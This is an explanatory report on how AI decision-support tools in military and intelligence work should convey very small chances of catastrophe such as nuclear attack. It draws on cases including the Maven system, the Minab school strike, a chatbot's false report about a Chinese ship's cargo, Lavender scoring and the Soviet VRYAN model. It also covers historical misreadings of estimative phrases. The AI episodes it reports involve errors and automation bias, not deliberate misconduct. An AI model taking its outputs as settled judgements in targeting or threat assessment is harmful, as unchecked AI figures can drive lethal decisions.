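# How AI decision-support tools for national security should present very small chances of catastrophe

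## What these tools report and why very small chances are hard to convey

Military and intelligence staffs use decision-support tools, which are software that gives a human decision-maker assessments, forecasts or options but does not itself decide. Many of the newer tools contain a language model, an AI system trained on text that can read reports, estimate probabilities and draft assessments. Most of the questions these tools handle are routine, such as which unit will run short of ammunition or which aircraft on the screen is unfamiliar. A few concern events that are very unlikely but would be catastrophic, above all a nuclear attack. For those questions, the wording and layout of the answer can matter as much as the probability it gives, because one reader may dismiss a small number while another sees the word "nuclear" and treats the same number as grounds for force.

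### What reaches the commander or minister

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, defines decision-support systems as tools that display, combine or analyse information, or propose ways to reach a goal. They don't make decisions, but they often influence them heavily. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of the military versions: taking in many kinds of data, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that carry out a decision, sharing one body of knowledge across a force, and connecting directly to existing systems. What users see depends on their job. An air defender sees the objects in the sky that might be a threat and the units free to intercept them. A commander responsible for a whole region sees unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour,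 an assessment of the risk, and suggestions for reducing it or deterring the adversary.

The output usually takes one of four forms, and several can share a screen.

- A score is a number attached to one item, such as 0.9 for an image that may show a missile launcher. It measures how well the image matches the category, and it carries no information about whether the launcher will fire.
- A ranked list puts items in order of concern. Something comes top even on a quiet day, so a high rank does not mean a high probability.
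- A written assessment puts the judgement in sentences, with phrases such as "remote chance".
- A set of options pairs the threat with possible responses. A response that the software leaves out may get no hearing at all.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how these forms combine in targeting. Analysts ask for targets and get a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian damage. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks again, and the tool returns a new option with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh that option. A human approves the strike, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already shaped the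 human's choice by then.

A national assessment takes a longer route. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) traces it for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The agencies can use AI to collect information or to process it. All-source analysts, who combine every kind of intelligence, then consider the AI's output alongside everything else they hold on the question. Their assessment goes to senior officials and to the ministers who attend the National Security Council. The body that produces the assessment remains responsible for checking the tool's accuracy and error rates. At each handover, someone can correct a wrong figure, but they may also drop an important caveat when summarising for more senior readers.

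Hughes and colleagues also interviewed analysts and officials and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to the output of a fictitious AI classifier. Decision-makers generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes, and they trusted a finding more when a non-AI source supported it. The exercise concerned election security, so it is only indirect evidence about a nuclear crisis. Still, forecasting an attack requires judging what another government intends as well as identifying events. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a missile in flight will land, but no tool can remove the uncertainty about whether a government will order a launch, and data about war are scarce.

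### Five terms

A *probability* is a number from 0% to 100% that measures how likely a statement is to be true or an event is to happen. A probability of 2% means that about two out of a hundred situations that looked like this one would end in the event. The number has little meaning unless the writer says what the event is and by when it would happen.

A *base rate* is how often an event happens in comparable situations, leaving aside any new evidence about the current one. A doctor who hears a cough in January starts from the share of January coughs that turn out to be pneumonia, then listens to the patient's chest for new evidence.

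*Analytic confidence* is how well founded an estimate is, separate from how probable the event is. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines it as the soundness and stability of the foundations for the probability. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. It can be confused with the "confidence level" beside an entry on a machine's target list, which is often only a score for that entry.

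A single number cannot convey both how likely an event is and how much evidence supports that estimate. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, that person might reasonably answer 1/3, the share of stars among the known faces. But the hidden faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the true probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, and the answer "1/3" conceals that uncertainty. Lohn gives a starker example in which two experts both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25%. One may have firm evidence, a quarter of it for the catastrophe and three quarters against, while the other may have almost no evidence either way.

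Lohn concludes that probability alone is the wrong tool for judging the risk of catastrophe caused by AI. He argues that policymakers should also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. His point also applies to nuclear attack in a crisis between two nuclear powers, since there are no past cases to count. It is less clear that this is an argument against stating a probability at all, because a minister who must choose a response will act on some sense of the odds, whether or not they are stated. Official practice is to state the probability and add a confidence rating.

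Stating a confidence level alongside a likelihood can confuse both analysts and their readers. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, bars US analysts from putting the two in the same sentence. Researchers at the US intelligence community's National Intelligence University reported in 2019 that the rule had not ended the confusion. In their example about two imaginary countries, it makes sense to say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow". They called it nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade, because thin evidence cannot support near-certainty.

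The same difficulty arises at the other end of the scale. "Almost no chance of attack, low confidence" looks just as odd, because "almost no chance" amounts to near-certainty that there will be no attack. It can still be a sensible judgement if the low figure comes from a base rate and the low confidence reflects the possibility that the present crisis may not resemble past ones. Readers can tell whether this is what the judgement means only if the assessment gives the source of the figure.

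*Expected harm* is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. Lohn traces the idea of risk as probability and consequence to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711.

An *action threshold* is the probability above which a given response does less expected harm than waiting. It depends on the response as well as the threat. Calling an adversary on a hotline does little harm, so it makes sense even at a very low probability. Attacking the adversary's missiles would require a far higher probability, if any could justify it. The threshold also depends on how a government values different harms, which is a political judgement. ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment for the sake of a policy, which includes nudging a probability over or under a threshold.

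### Where the official words run out

"Very small" here means below about 5%. The British and American intelligence services each tie set phrases to ranges of probability, but neither has separate phrases for different chances below about 5%. The lowest British range, "remote chance", runs from just above zero to about 5%. The lowest American range, "almost no chance" or "remote", runs from 1% to 5%, and ODNI provides no separate term for chances below 1%.

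A British analyst would call both one chance in twenty and one chance in a million remote, although the first is 50,000 times as likely. The six higher ranges, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", run from about 10% to just under 100%, so together they cover a factor of only about ten. Grouping such different small chances together hardly matters for most subjects, because nobody acts differently on a 0.1% chance and a 4% chance that a trade minister will resign. It matters a great deal when the event could kill millions, since the expected harm at 4% is forty times the expected harm at 0.1%. ODNI tells analysts that examining alternatives is particularly important "when low probability events could produce high-impact results". An analyst who does so and finds a small chance of disaster has only one step on the scale for reporting it.

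People have little feel for very small probabilities, so a number alone is not enough. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant, with comparisons to other risks such as death in a car accident, to test whether they could judge which plants were safer. The researchers concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart. The participants were laypeople, so the study does not show how trained officials would perform.

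Commanders are also slow to learn from experience whether a reported 1% chance should have been 0.1%. Suppose a tool reports a 1% chance of attack on fifty occasions. If the figure is right every time and the occasions are independent, there is still about a 60% chance that no attack occurs on any of them. If the true figure is 0.1%, that chance is about 95%. A commander who has seen fifty such warnings and no attack therefore has little evidence about which figure was correct, but may well feel certain that the warnings were worthless.

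### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat a small chance as a certainty. The reader focuses on the outcome, forgets the likelihood, and plans as though the attack were coming. The "one percent doctrine" attributed to US Vice President Dick Cheney made this a rule. The opposite error is to treat a small chance as zero. The reader takes "remote" to mean "no", drops the item from the agenda, and skips even cheap precautions. The same person can make both errors within a week, because people often ignore a small chance until something brings it vividly to mind, and then give it too much weight.

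People can give an AI tool's output too much weight or too little. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, decision-makers anchor on an early AI report that predicts an imminent attack, and their sense of threat stays high even after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. Hughes and colleagues also describe decision-makers who disregard a tool's output because a different AI system has recently failed in public. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The ICRC considers this bias especially pronounced under pressure, and warns that a person who relies on the output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp". Because people with this bias tend to accept whatever figure the tool shows, a false reassurance can lead to complacency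 as easily as a false warning can lead to an attack.

Simple multiplication makes the error of certainty look respectable. Take a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people:

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths.

Judged by that line alone, any response that would kill fewer than 100,000 people seems worth it, and that could include starting a war. A one in ten thousand chance of a billion deaths gives the same expected number of deaths. Someone can always make the probability seem irrelevant by describing a worse catastrophe.

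The multiplication is correct, and rounding the chance down to zero would be a mistake, since 100,000 expected deaths is ample reason to double-check a sensor or pick up a telephone. But the line assumes that the response would remove the danger. Force might fail or provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, so the danger of acting needs its own estimate beside the danger of waiting. The result also depends on the probability, which is the least certain number in the line. Expected deaths fall to 10,000 if the true chance is one in ten thousand and rise to a million if it is one in a hundred, and staff can seldom rule out errors of that size for an event that has never happened.

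### An invented case

The difficulties are easier to follow in one concrete situation. The case is fictional, and all its figures are made up for illustration.

State A and State B both have nuclear weapons and are in a crisis. One night, State A's satellites detect State B's mobile launchers, which can carry nuclear missiles, leaving their garrisons. State A's decision-support tool must report the chance that State B will launch a nuclear strike within the next 72 hours.

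State A would expect to see this movement before an attack. It would also expect to see it if State B were holding an exercise, or if State B feared an attack itself and wanted its launchers out of the garrisons, where they are easy to hit. State A cannot see the crews' orders. The tool's report will go through analysts and senior officials to the head of government, who can wait, take precautions short of force, or strike the launchers.

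Such a report first covers where AI already feeds into threat assessments and how leaders have misread small chances in the past. Staff then have to derive the probability, obtain an estimate from an AI model, express it, and compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting. After that, they check for legal compliance, present the options, and test the finished page on the people who will use it.

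## Where AI already feeds military and intelligence threat assessment

Far more is publicly known about AI tools that help choose targets than about tools that estimate the chance of an attack. Strikes leave evidence and sometimes lead to inquiries, while much of the public information about forecasting tools comes from the companies that sell them.

### Maven and language models on defence networks

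Palantir, a US software company, makes the best documented of these tools, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of a project the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. It now draws on surveillance data, intelligence and other sources, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, users plan strikes by clicking and dragging items within one program, and work that took hours or days now takes minutes. NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the part of the alliance that plans and runs its operations.

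Public descriptions of Maven focus on the target list and planning tools, with little detail on how the screen shows uncertainty. According to Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024 and later repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may well have improved since then, but if accuracy can halve with the weather, a score means little unless the user knows the conditions in which it was produced.

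Language models have spread across the same organisations. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. A month later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), US military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

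Some of these models have been used in combat. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Decoder. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), published by the advocacy outlet Truthout, reports that the US government told a court it had used Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. The government was defending Musk's data centre at the time, so it had a reason to stress the model's military value.

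Intelligence agencies started earlier, and by 2024 thousands of US analysts were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarises public and commercial data and answers follow-up questions. The agencies were wary of such tools even then. The headline of Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) included the advice to treat generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend". A chatbot writes fluently whether its evidence is strong or weak, and an analyst who wants a probability or a list of gaps in the evidence usually has to ask.

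### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped their forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace averaged less than a minute and a half per target, but many teams worked at once, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. US officials said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

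A UN fact-finding mission found that a US airstrike that first day hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with two cruise missiles. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other death tolls are higher, and Iranian state media reported 182.

As of November 26, the Pentagon had published no findings of its own. Investigators sent theirs in April to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials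 speaking to journalists.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the fullest account of how the school reached the target list, which came from Bloomberg's sources. Military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven then recommended it for attack. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The specialists who assess harm to civilians never examined the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

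Information that could have corrected the label had been available for years. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site long before the war, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not exchange the information. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

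Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target, and Semafor's sources blame people.

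Much of what these accounts say is compatible. Software can work as designed and still pass on a false label, and a human can make the final decision after reading a list the software assembled. Old data is the best-supported explanation, since nearly every account includes it. Fewer sources support the claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven, and only the unpublished inquiry could show how much any overreliance mattered.

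Speed makes outdated data more dangerous. Suppose 2% of the sites in a database change their use each year and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, about 18% of the labels are wrong, so a list of 1,000 sites would contain about 180 errors even if the software copied every entry perfectly. With faster processing, a commander sees more of these errors each day and has less time to check each entry, though the error rate stays the same.

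More time would help only if someone used it to look for fresh evidence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the deaths he had studied often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI can speed up that kind of error, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Such errors also happened before AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel.

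Minab was a targeting failure based on a mistaken belief about what a building was being used for, which a recent photograph could have corrected. Nobody there was forecasting a catastrophe, so the strike gives no error rate for forecasts of what a government will do. But similar mistakes could affect the facts that go into those forecasts. In the invented crisis, an outdated record of where State B trains its launcher crews could make an ordinary exercise look like preparation for war.

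The war also showed that hitting many targets does not necessarily make anyone safer. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still striking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. A commander therefore cannot assume from a long target list that striking everything on it would remove the threat.

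### A false report about a Chinese ship

A less deadly incident from the same war is a closer example of threat assessment. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode, citing four unnamed sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

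In CNN's account, as Schuler describes it, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

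The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so the account depends on those sources. If they are right, the second use of AI did as much damage as the first. A colleague who saw a raw chatbot answer might have asked what it was based on. Once the claim was in the house style, the people planning the operation could not easily see that it came from an AI's reading of a cargo document. British researchers have since tested ways of reporting AI-derived intelligence to officials, but readers can apply these methods only if they know AI was involved.

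Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said in August that AI-enabled analysis lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, 2026). He also warned that adversaries' use of simple AI tools is undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

### A score that works as permission

Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation *"Lavender"*, for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system of that name that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Commanders chose a cut-off, and everyone above it became a potential target. Lowering the cut-off lengthened the list, which at one point reached about 37,000 people.

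The officers said the army approved use of the list after a check of a sample found it about 90% accurate. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ on what the software did and how carefully people checked its output. Outsiders cannot determine which is correct because they have no access to the system.

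If the officers' account is correct, the cut-off served as a threshold for action, even though the rating did not account for the harm a strike would do to bystanders. A rating of 80 also does not necessarily mean an 80% probability. A warning display that turned red above a set chance of attack would encourage the same mistake, because staff could treat the colour as a decision someone had already made.

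### Products that claim to see a war coming

Some companies sell forecasts. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Rhombus Power, a Californian firm, said its software had predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. The firm has also explored giving Taiwan similar warnings about Chinese military activity. One success is weak evidence of accuracy, because a product that regularly predicted invasions would eventually be right about one. A buyer would need the full list of forecasts, including predicted attacks that never came, to check whether events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

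Even if events that a product rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, that would be little evidence of how well it estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance. Testing estimates that small would take thousands of forecasts.

The Chinese company MizarVision claims on its website that it located US weapons in the Middle East before the war and exposed the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company does not disclose its customers or data sources. Still, if rivals can buy this kind of tracking, they may see a government's defensive precautions within hours and have to judge whether the intent is defensive.

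China's armed forces have their own decision-support tool, StarSee, which combines intelligence and a picture of the current situation for commanders. This description covers only the tool's purpose and doesn't show how well it forecasts.

### Nuclear warning and the promise of human control

Plans for AI in nuclear forces focus on the stages before a decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that better data integration and decision support were important to modernising nuclear command, control and communications. Through that network of sensors, links and headquarters, a president would learn of an attack and order a response. AI could compare radar and satellite readings faster than people can, pick out false alarms and give leaders more time to think.

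AI might also calm a crisis. During a recent confrontation between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases, lowering the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues tested how language models answer questions about nuclear policy, and they caution that the models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people in control.

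Promises of human control over nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the last step in the process. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Britain and France joined the United States in using similar language that year.

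Even the broader wording allows a human to take part at every stage without checking what the software produced. The analyst who sent out the report on the Chinese ship was a human in the loop, and so were the officers who prepared to act on it. In the invented crisis, State A's head of government could keep either promise as worded and still order a strike because of a probability that a language model estimated and nobody examined.

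## How leaders have misread small and uncertain chances

Leaders misread estimates of danger long before language models could write them. The cases below run from 1951 to 2023, and in several of them the chance was uncertain but not small. Those cases still matter here because the same mistakes do more damage when the chance is very small, where a reader can be wrong by a factor of ten without noticing.

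### Two phrases that hid the odds

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most senior joint assessment, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Yugoslavia's communist government had broken with Moscow three years earlier. The agencies could not tell which course the Kremlin would choose, but they judged that military and propaganda preparations in the Soviet satellite states made an attack a "serious possibility".

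Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the text, later described the exchange in *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after publication, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planner, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

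The board had agreed on the wording but not on what probability it meant. This troubled Kent more than the State Department's misreading did, because this was the office's twenty-ninth estimate and the board might have disagreed in the same way about any of the others. A vague phrase is easy to approve in committee because each member can read their own number into it. An update later that spring repeated the phrase "serious possibility".

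Yugoslavia was not invaded. The United States signed a military aid agreement with it in November 1951, but Kent traces no decision to either reading of the phrase, so the case is evidence of confusion but not of harm. The confusion extended beyond that board. David Wark surveyed the use of such phrases for the CIA in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions. Kent's remedy was a table tying words to percentages, a forerunner of today's probability scales.

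Ten years later, President John F. Kennedy received another vague estimate. The CIA wanted to land a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, evaluated the plan and concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

The same memorandum contained plenty of reasons for doubt:

- Ultimate success depended on a sizeable popular uprising or on substantial reinforcements. Without either, the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. It had 32,000 men, against a landing force of about 1,000.
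- The Chiefs had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports.
- The exiles had received no training in amphibious landings.
- Supply arrangements would fail against moderate, determined resistance.

The Chiefs gave no number for "fair". In Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion, David Gray, the general who led the evaluation, recalled that his team had meant about a 30% chance of success. He was speaking long after the event, but 30% fits the doubts listed in the memorandum better than a favorable reading of "fair" does. Kennedy's advisers also had a more optimistic assessment from Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge. A chronology reposted by the A-Mark Foundation quotes him giving the exiles "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least of starting a damaging civil war. Someone who read both documents could easily have concluded that the military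 and the CIA agreed.

The phrase also depended on conditions that did not fit the actual operation. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs' conclusion held only if significant local support developed within the first two days. Yet by November 1960 Bissell had decided to rely mainly on the landing force because Cuba had no organised underground, according to the Harvard case study *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*. The Chiefs had also assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad. In March the CIA drew up other options, and the Chiefs chose the Bay of Pigs as the best of three but rated all three below the original plan. Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs landing. About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

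A figure of 30% might not have stopped Kennedy, who had other reasons to go ahead. But it would have been harder to mistake for encouragement, and someone would have had to revise it when the landing site changed.

### One percent, treated as certain

In late November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney that two Pakistani nuclear experts had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan weeks before the September 11 attacks and discussed how to build a nuclear device. In his 2007 memoir, *At the Center of the Storm*, Tenet recounts that Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. The CIA's senior analyst on the subject replied that a traditional assessment would be that it probably did not, and added, "But I can't assure you they don't."

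The journalist Ron Suskind and Tenet give different versions of Cheney's response. Suskind, reading from his book on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, quotes Cheney as saying of a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a weapon that "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". In Tenet's version, the 1% is the chance that al-Qaeda already had a weapon, and "you have to pursue it as if it were true". Pursuing a lead means investigating it, which is a much narrower instruction than responding as though it were proved. Neither version is a transcript, and Tenet, as a member of that government, had an interest in the milder one.

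In both accounts the number came from Cheney. The analyst had said "probably do not", which could mean any chance from slightly under half to almost zero, and had added that he could not give an assurance, which nobody could have given. A policymaker who has heard only that a catastrophe cannot be excluded will supply a figure or decide without one. In Suskind's account, Cheney went further and said that the matter was "not about our analysis". If the response does not depend on the analysis, revising the chance from 1% to 0.01% will not affect it.

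Bush sent Tenet to Pakistan the next day. Tenet asked President Pervez Musharraf to investigate the scientists properly and to inventory Pakistan's nuclear material. One of the scientists, questioned with American polygraphs, confirmed the meeting and admitted sketching a rough bomb design for al-Qaeda. A 1% chance was more than enough to justify such modest steps.

The remark's influence on the 2003 invasion of Iraq is much less certain. The only documented facts are that Cheney made some such remark about al-Qaeda and nuclear weapons, and that Tenet's trip followed. The rest comes from Suskind, who claims in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that the rule guided US policy for years and made suspicion alone enough to justify action. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the administration plainly did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty, and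 describes the doctrine as a way to justify neglecting unwelcome analysis. Tenet denies that Cheney meant the rule to cover all threats, and writes that he does not know when the Iraq war became inevitable.

Historians have not settled the question either. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023), a survey of twenty years of scholarship, finds many explanations. A discussion published by SHAFR (2024), the society of historians of US foreign relations, describes Melvyn Leffler's recent history as making fear a main driver of the decision. That is consistent with Suskind's account without confirming it, and War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* criticises Leffler for trusting officials' memoirs and interviews too much. Another reason for caution is that in October 2002 US intelligence wrongly told the government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who believed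 this did not need a one percent rule to act as if Iraq had them.

People can overestimate a probability because they see that experts are worried. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012), Baruch Fischhoff describes a 2005 survey about bird flu. Most of the public health experts put the chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years at around 10%. Technology experts, who didn't specialize in the subject, gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they had probably noticed the specialists' worry and assumed that the probability must be high, even though a 10% chance of a disease that might kill 15% of those infected was already reason enough to worry.

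### VRYAN: an index of strength read as a warning of attack

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, built the closest historical parallel to a modern decision-support tool. It was a computer model to detect when the United States might be tempted to strike first, named VRYAN from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Much of what is public about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released most of the text in 2015.

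The model held about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, chosen from the factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. Some 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against a US first strike |
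| 45 | The score the model had calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical level, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board also relays a claim, whose source remains blacked out, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40.

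VRYAN's score of 45 measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, not the probability of an attack. It became a warning of attack only because the KGB assumed that a sufficiently superior United States might strike, and nothing in the database could test that assumption. Bad harvests or a stagnant Soviet economy could push the score towards the danger line even if American plans had not changed. Analysts can at least count the false alarms from a sensor that reports missiles in flight, but the KGB had no past surprise nuclear attacks to check VRYAN against.

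The board suspected that Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, trusted the model more because it looked scientific. In 1981 the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the new US administration was preparing for war, and VRYAN grew into a worldwide search for signs of those preparations. Some officers in the field complained that rushed deadlines had led to badly conceived instructions. Officers ordered to look for preparations for an attack also have a strong incentive to report some.

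It is unclear how much any of this influenced the Politburo. The board found no evidence that the model was connected to war plans or that the leaders had based contingency plans on its results. The leaders did have some reason to feel vulnerable. US simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that after an American surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required.

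American analysts disagreed about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. In November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in releasing nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Two US estimates in 1984 stated a strong belief that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed their warnings as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later held that the evidence had never supported such a confident conclusion and that at least some Soviet leaders were truly afraid. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also concluded that the scare was real. A 1995 study, published by Burr and Savranskaya (2009), drew on interviews with former Soviet officials and found that US analysts had understated Moscow's fear of a first strike. Contrary to the popular account, the historian Simon Miles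 concluded in 2020, using archives from former Soviet-bloc countries, that Soviet leaders did not mistake Able Archer for the start of a war. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since a government can fear an enemy's long-term intentions without expecting an immediate attack.

The 1984 estimates failed to warn the president that if Soviet fear was genuine and he dismissed it, provocative exercises could raise the risk of war. They should have included this warning even if analysts thought genuine fear was the least likely explanation. The board called this omission the critical defect in the whole episode. During Able Archer, the officers in charge saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond in kind. The board judged that they had acted correctly, on instinct and without any guidance.

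### Several numbers at once

Replacing words with numbers would have helped in 1951 and 1961, but numbers can also confuse. In the spring of 2011, US officials debated whether bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects the estimates that published accounts attribute to a meeting that March. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of those present said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%.

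President Barack Obama reportedly complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and that the probabilities disguised uncertainty. He settled on fifty-fifty, lower than most of his advisers' figures, and then ordered the raid that found and killed bin Laden on 2 May.

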